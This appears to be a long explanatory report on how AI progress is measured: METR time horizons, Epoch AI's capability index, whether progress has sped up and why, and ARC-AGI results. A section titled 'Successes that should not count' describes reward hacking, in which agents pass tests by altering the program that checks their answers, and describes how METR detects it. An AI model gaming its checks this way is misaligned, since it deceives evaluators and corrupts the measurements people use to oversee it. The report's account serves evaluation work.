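In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the time scale arbitrary. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They argue that one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding half the time on each. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than anything about GPT-4.

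Critics are right that the length of a time horizon depends on which tasks are chosen. Version 1.1 of METR's measure lowered one GPT-4 model's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, mostly because the tasks changed. METR accepts that time horizons differ between fields and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, but it found similar exponential growth in other fields. If the time a task takes people were unrelated to how hard it is for AI, it would be hard to explain why so many models of different ages fall near one trend line.

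Difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

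GPT-4's horizon was inside the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it, so part of the rise between them did not require solving harder tasks. Since then, horizons have grown from one hour to 12 or more, a range in which tasks that take humans longer are also harder.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can score. The agent doesn't have to deal with other people, few tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. In the March 2025 paper, METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared the awkward features of real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result.

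The 30% figure usefully corrects the early headlines, but it applies to models available in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, and doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do. It also measures the level at one point in time, and a low level can still rise quickly.

METR agrees with much of the objection. It recommends comparing an agent with a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, because its human testers had no background either. An experienced employee might finish the same work much sooner. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The November update included more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at those that call for judgement than at coding.

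Lee expects the difficulty to grow as tasks get longer. A one-hour task can be self-contained, but a project that takes months usually involves other people and changing goals. Managers find it hard to judge how well a person has done such a project, so it may not be possible to score an AI's work on one fairly and automatically.

### Successes that should not count

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for instance by altering the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for signs of reward hacking in the records of its runs. Several reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

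These decisions can make a large difference. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with its 12-hour horizon, had cheated in one of every ten successes at every task length. Without those successes, its horizon would fall to about 8.6 hours. If every model cheated at the same rate, the doubling time would hardly change. If newer models cheated more often and reviewers missed it, growth would look faster than it was.

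Memorised answers are harder to detect. METR drew its 97 tasks from a larger set, and about 34% of the tasks in that set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. This probably raised some scores, but Witkin doesn't estimate by how much. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since most of the tasks had no published solution.

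### Linking many benchmarks in one index

METR has to build and time its own tasks. The ECI relies on benchmark results instead, and it deals with saturation by linking old tests to new ones. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had answered different questions. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores closest to all the recorded ones.

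The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models connect them. Suppose that a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one:

- On the easy test, a model from 2023 scores 50% and a model from 2024 scores 88%. By the formula, the 2024 model is 2 units more capable.
- On the hard test, the 2024 model scores 27% and a model from 2026 scores 73%. The 2026 model is therefore another 2 units ahead.

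The 2026 model is 4 units above the 2023 model. The formula predicts that if they swapped tests, the 2026 model would score 98% on the easy one and the 2023 model would score 5% on the hard one. Both scores would be close to the limits of the test, so neither test alone could have measured the whole gap.

In this example, the estimated gap between 2023 and 2026 depends on the 2024 model. If its developer had trained it on questions from the easy test, its 88% would be too high, and so would the estimated gap. A real index uses many models and benchmarks that overlap, so one misleading score distorts the estimates less. It also needs the extra data to estimate the parameter *a*, which differs between benchmarks. But if developers trained for most of the benchmarks at once, the overlap would not reveal it.

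Researchers can study the trend when many years are on one scale, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the ECI as one of four measures to do so. The scale's zero and the size of a point are conventions, because adding 100 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every a.

Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which depends on the benchmark's a. If a is 0.2 per point, one extra point raises a score from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to about 92%. Zero on the scale has no special meaning, so one extra point does not make a model 1% more capable, and a model at 150 is not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100.

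Equal steps on the index need not be equally useful either. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would matter far more than any later improvement. The ECI gets evenly spaced points by assuming that scores follow the logistic formula. The points are therefore good for predicting scores on similar tests but don't translate directly into economic or scientific value.

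A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI. Nor does the highest score on the index guarantee professional-quality work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tried on Epoch AI's own work.

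## Has progress sped up, and what drives it?

AI has improved about twice as fast on tests of mathematics and programming since reasoning models arrived in 2024 as it did before. More computing power, better methods and better data have all driven the longer trend, but researchers disagree widely about how much each has contributed. Leading companies can probably keep expanding their computing power at the present rate for only a few more years, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

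### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Scores are noisy, so a curve can seem to bend upwards by chance. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to rule this out by checking which kinds of curve best predicted later results. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine learning code. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration.

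They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The six in between were a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, a line with at most one bend, a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

A flexible curve can match past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers used cross-validation. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. Then they added one more data point, fitted the curves again and repeated the test. The main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only models that set a record, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

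Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these three best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish whether progress sped up once or keeps getting faster. The distinction matters little over six months but enormously over five years.

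On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the results best. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in pace reliably.

The researchers doubt that the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and programming. The three measures that show it depend heavily on these two fields. Companies have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because solutions can be verified. The measures also overlap, so they provide less evidence than three independent ones would. Progress in legal advice or management may not have sped up at all, but Epoch AI couldn't find out because it lacked benchmarks in other fields with a long enough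 history.

### Could a one-off jump explain it?

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a record on the ECI, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points and 13 to 18 points, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

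The date is odd because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. This is probably a result of the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. A jump in September would instead make the second line steeper and move the bend to an earlier date. So reasoning models may have brought a single gain, after which progress returned to its old speed.

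In September 2026 Epoch AI published an update with separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The lines need not meet, so any jump between them can be measured. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

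If progress had then returned to the old rate, the trend would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but it reached 162. The jump accounts for about a quarter of reasoning models' lead over the old trend by that date, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

The evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is weak. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on the ECI's existing trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanation was chance or an unusually large training run. In Epoch AI's update, a straight line still describes reasoning models well, and no model beat Claude Fable 5's June score before September.

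### Training computation and effective compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,600 times as many. Its training run is the largest in Epoch's estimate, but companies have disclosed little about their training since early 2025.

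Developers also learn to get more from each operation. Effective compute combines the two: it is the physical training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2026 it uses 5 × 10^26, and its new methods need only a third of the computation for the same result. In 2025 terms its effective compute is

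5 × 10^26 × 3 = 1.5 × 10^27

so it would have needed 15 times its original budget to get the same model with the old methods. A second year like this would bring the factor to 225.

The threefold gain in efficiency is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which means effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, physical computation accounts for 70% of that growth if efficiency doubles each year and 47% if it rises sixfold.

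### How fast do methods improve?

Most researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well. OpenAI used about as much computation to train the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as it had for GPT-3, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. That suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The newsletter also collects estimates by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and adds its author's own guess, which includes post-training.

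| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The intervals are wide because few models have both a known training budget and a score on a test that stayed in use for years. Comparing only a few models can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from these two models gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. But OpenAI may have had better methods than xAI for some time, rather than gaining them in that month.

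Developers differ greatly at any one date. In mathematics, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency had a 186-fold advantage over one at the 10th, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

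Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things. Two measure the cost of training a model, and the third measures the cost of running one.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most well-known refinements saved less than half the computation. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total gain was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

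Most of the difference may come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the attention-based design of today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves for both designs to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and estimated that the transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

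The other change corrected how developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, and it contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything that did not depend on scale contributed a factor of 2.6. All the factors multiplied together give a gain of about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

On this account, companies can appear to invent better methods every year when they are mostly running one good method on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. If computing budgets stopped growing, much of the measured progress in efficiency would stop too.

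The weak point of the 352-fold figure is its extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the figure extends a curve by about five powers of ten, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports the general picture with data on real models. At the frontier, training computation rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry gave gains equivalent to only about a 7.5-fold increase. But Epoch AI's newsletter points out that models improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training computation, and scale alone can't explain that improvement.

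### Better data

Better data may explain some of the progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that much of the progress people credit to algorithms comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and they often have one model write training material for another.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea for pretraining. They trained small models on combinations of published recipes for building and training a model and public collections of text, both from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The makers of the 2025 collection searched a far larger part of the web with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. The newer text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold,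 and the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

This is good evidence about small models, but the largest run used only 10^19 operations, one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total. A small model can store little of its training text, so clean text probably helps it more than it helps a large one. Patel and Han also think newer designs are valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit their experiment could not show.

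A developer can save even more computation by training a small model on a larger model's output, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself, so distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself create stronger models.

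### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning depends on earlier progress in pretraining. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but Millidge notes that pretrained models have become good enough to succeed some of the time. Developers also need practice environments, each with a task and a way to check the result. In February 2026, the data company Scale AI reported that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved such environments (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026).

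Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that switching to the first reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, but these models' longer answers also cost more. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from people being willing to spend more on running models. However, Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so the extra cost of a given ability doesn't last long.

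### Why the shares are hard to separate

Gains from different improvements overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one by one, they got a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM instead of the 21.7-fold gain that multiplication predicts. In Patel and Han's experiment, the newest recipe and the newest text together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold over the same period.

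The shares of progress credited to algorithms and to hardware also depend on how one counts gains that appear only at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when training runs became 30 times as large. One could reasonably credit the increase to the transformer, because an LSTM would not have provided it, or to the chips, because the transformer gave only a 6.3-fold advantage at the smaller scale.

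Statistics can't settle what drives progress, because budgets, methods and data have all improved together year after year. The acceleration of 2024 is even harder to explain because, within a few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computation to produce answers. They also publish very little about how much computation they use after pretraining.

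### What can keep growing?

Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the chip supply. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

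The two companies can't increase their share forever. If they began with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would have about half after two years and 82% after three. In You's example, where the world total triples each year, their share would reach about 80% after five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

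Money would then become a harder limit. The largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the figure for 2027 at over $1 trillion. You calculates that fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current world output. You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

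In the shorter term, companies can still raise money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that investment by five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly depend on reserves, borrowing or new investors. But an August case study concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

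AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Electricity is still a small part of the cost. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so companies can afford to pay well for power if someone can supply it in time.

The fast memory that feeds data to AI chips made up 63% of their component costs by spring 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. It matters most for running models, because a chip has to keep fetching the model's weights while the model generates output. Newer hardware has helped. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even so, *The Epoch Brief* estimates that demand for model output is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Serving customers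 also competes with training for chips.

It is less certain how much data will limit progress. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed archive. New practice environments and model-written text may provide further gains, but nobody outside the companies knows how well model-written text works at full scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it.

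Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects growth in computation to slow by around 2029 because of limited investment or chip-factory capacity, with AI progress slowing perhaps two or three years later. It doesn't expect a sudden stop, since companies that held their spending constant would still add chips every year and could keep improving their methods.

### Is reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

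The computation used for reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast at first because it started so small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes one. Raising reinforcement learning tenfold increases the total by only about 9%, from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third would bring it to 1,100. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computation budget.

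Companies may already have taken those steps. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much computation as pretraining. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 three months later implied 100%, though Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably lower. Redwood Research warned in May 2025 that progress might slow once this catch-up ended. *From Grind to Grasp* describes the same pattern for new methods in general, with slow development followed by rapid gains as their use spreads, and then smaller gains.

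The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The ECI record rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026, as fast as in the first year of reasoning models, and time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months according to METR's November estimate. Computation is also only one limit on reinforcement learning. Better models help people write and check new practice environments faster, so progress can speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Still, some companies may have started with more room to expand than xAI had, so the boost may be lasting longer than expected.

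Even a temporary boost would have a lasting effect. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would remain about nine times as long as without the boost. Models would reach every later level nearly two years earlier.

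## How quickly can systems work out an unfamiliar task?

In March 2026 the best AI models could barely play a set of simple video games that came without instructions. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all of them, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the latest of three benchmarks that Chollet and ARC Prize built to test adaptation. Part of the improvement came from software that lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Practice on similar games may explain another part, but too little is public about the training to say how much.

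### Puzzles on coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid is 3 by 3, with some cells coloured and the rest black. The second is 9 by 9, with a 3 by 3 block in the matching position for each cell of the first. If the cell is coloured, the block is a copy of the whole first grid. Otherwise the block is black.

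People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising solved ones should not help much.

The puzzles were hard for machines for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a method called test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's own examples, reached 53.5%. That December an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a separate set of 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark's public puzzles. By November 2026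 several models had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. Scores dropped to almost nothing, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports 3% for o3. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

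Some of this rise probably comes from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not say which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, so its training data had probably included many such puzzles.

### A game with no stated goal

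ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players know which controls are available and that they should try to win, but they have to work out what counts as winning.

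ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one of the public games, ls20. The player steers an object around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object, putting the symbol through a series of changes on the way so that the two match. A newcomer presses keys to see what moves, then has to work out what the symbol is for, how to change it and what ends the level. They also have to discover that they have three lives.

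The first level of each game is a tutorial. Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, and ARC Prize's general limit for random play was one win in 10,000 tries.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The benchmark measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to complete a level it has never seen. This is a rough version of Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, with moves standing in for experience. For each level, let h be the median number of moves among the people who completed it and a the number the AI took. Then

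level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 18, 20, 27 and 45 moves, so h is 20. An AI that takes 25 moves gets (20 ÷ 25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the AI after five times h, here 100 moves, so an AI that finishes on its last move gets 4%. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs a lot of trial and error gets little credit even if it completes the level.

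The 1.15 limits the reward for an unusually short solution. A level's maximum score under the formula is 1.15², or 132%, although the paper's text gives it as 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An AI that equals the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth gets

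(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%

for the game. No game can earn more than the weighted share of levels completed, so the maximum is 100%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Thinking is free, since only moves that act on the game count. A model can write pages of reasoning before every move without losing a point.

### What people can do

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and were cut off at 30. The designers tested 414 candidate games and kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level. They revised or dropped the others.

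ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can finish each one. This is partly because of how ARC Prize chose the games. Individuals often fail. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

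Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. The median used in scoring sets a higher standard because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

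When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very fast, but they depend heavily on the harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's results page lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2.

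| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The harness changes which November model leads. Fable 5.2 is ahead when both models get the same plain interface, and GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead when each uses its developer's settings.

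### How Astra played

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The model ran in its provider's harness at the highest reasoning setting.

Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have understood it, to play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would continue to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. It saw efficiency as a clear divide between people and machines. In the 2025 preview contest, the winning program used 255,964 moves to complete 18 levels, mostly by informed guessing.

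The comparison favors the model somewhat more than it appears to. Testers earned money for finishing games but no bonus for using few moves, and they were under time pressure, so it made sense for them to learn by pressing keys to see what happened. Astra could think at length before each move without penalty. Still, it needed less interaction with each game than people did, which is what ARC Prize set out to measure.

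Astra also wrote itself unusually compact notes. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, it invented a shorthand for the state of the screen, the controls and its plans. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the number after "to" is the target length. Other notes matched each control to the coordinates of the cell to click. In another game, the notes recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

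Such notes amount to a small model of the game, which lets Astra plan a sequence of moves instead of testing each one on the screen. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a different harness that could execute code, Astra also wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and a program to check its predictions against the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so those runs are not a fair comparison with people.

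In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the notes because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He said the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### How much did the harness contribute?

OpenAI examined the official harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most about 42 screens. Some levels take people 50 moves, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

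Keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. Chollet accepted such general settings if they are available to all customers and developers report them and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

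The provider's harness gives a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember their earlier thinking. But better memory can't explain the whole jump. Sol had the same two advantages in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the private ones where Astra scored 99.9%. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the standard-harness scores as the proper comparison and still calls the increase enormous.

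Older models may have had more ability than their official scores showed. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, a model that officially scored 30.2%. This would make the advance look less sudden, but a harness can contain its builders' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves. High scores reported outside ARC Prize's own tests therefore need to be checked on private games.

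### Did Astra learn to adapt or practise for the test?

ARC Prize's analysis does not settle whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Developers had a strong reason to train on such games, and a model can generate and solve them in bulk for practice. According to a comment in a Hacker News discussion opened by intenex, Chollet warned in February, before the launch, that scores would rise fast if large companies targeted the benchmark as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2.

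Plain memorisation is unlikely, because ARC Prize kept the test games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. It counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs. Some private games could leak, because ARC Prize has to send 55 of them to companies' servers when it tests their models. It keeps the other 55 out of these tests.

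Practice at exploring this sort of game is a more plausible explanation. DeepMind's AdA learned new tasks within a few trials after training on a huge pool of tasks in the same simulated world. A language model could likewise practise on thousands of invented grid games and become good at discovering hidden rules. It would then be adapting to each new game, but its skill might not extend far beyond similar games.

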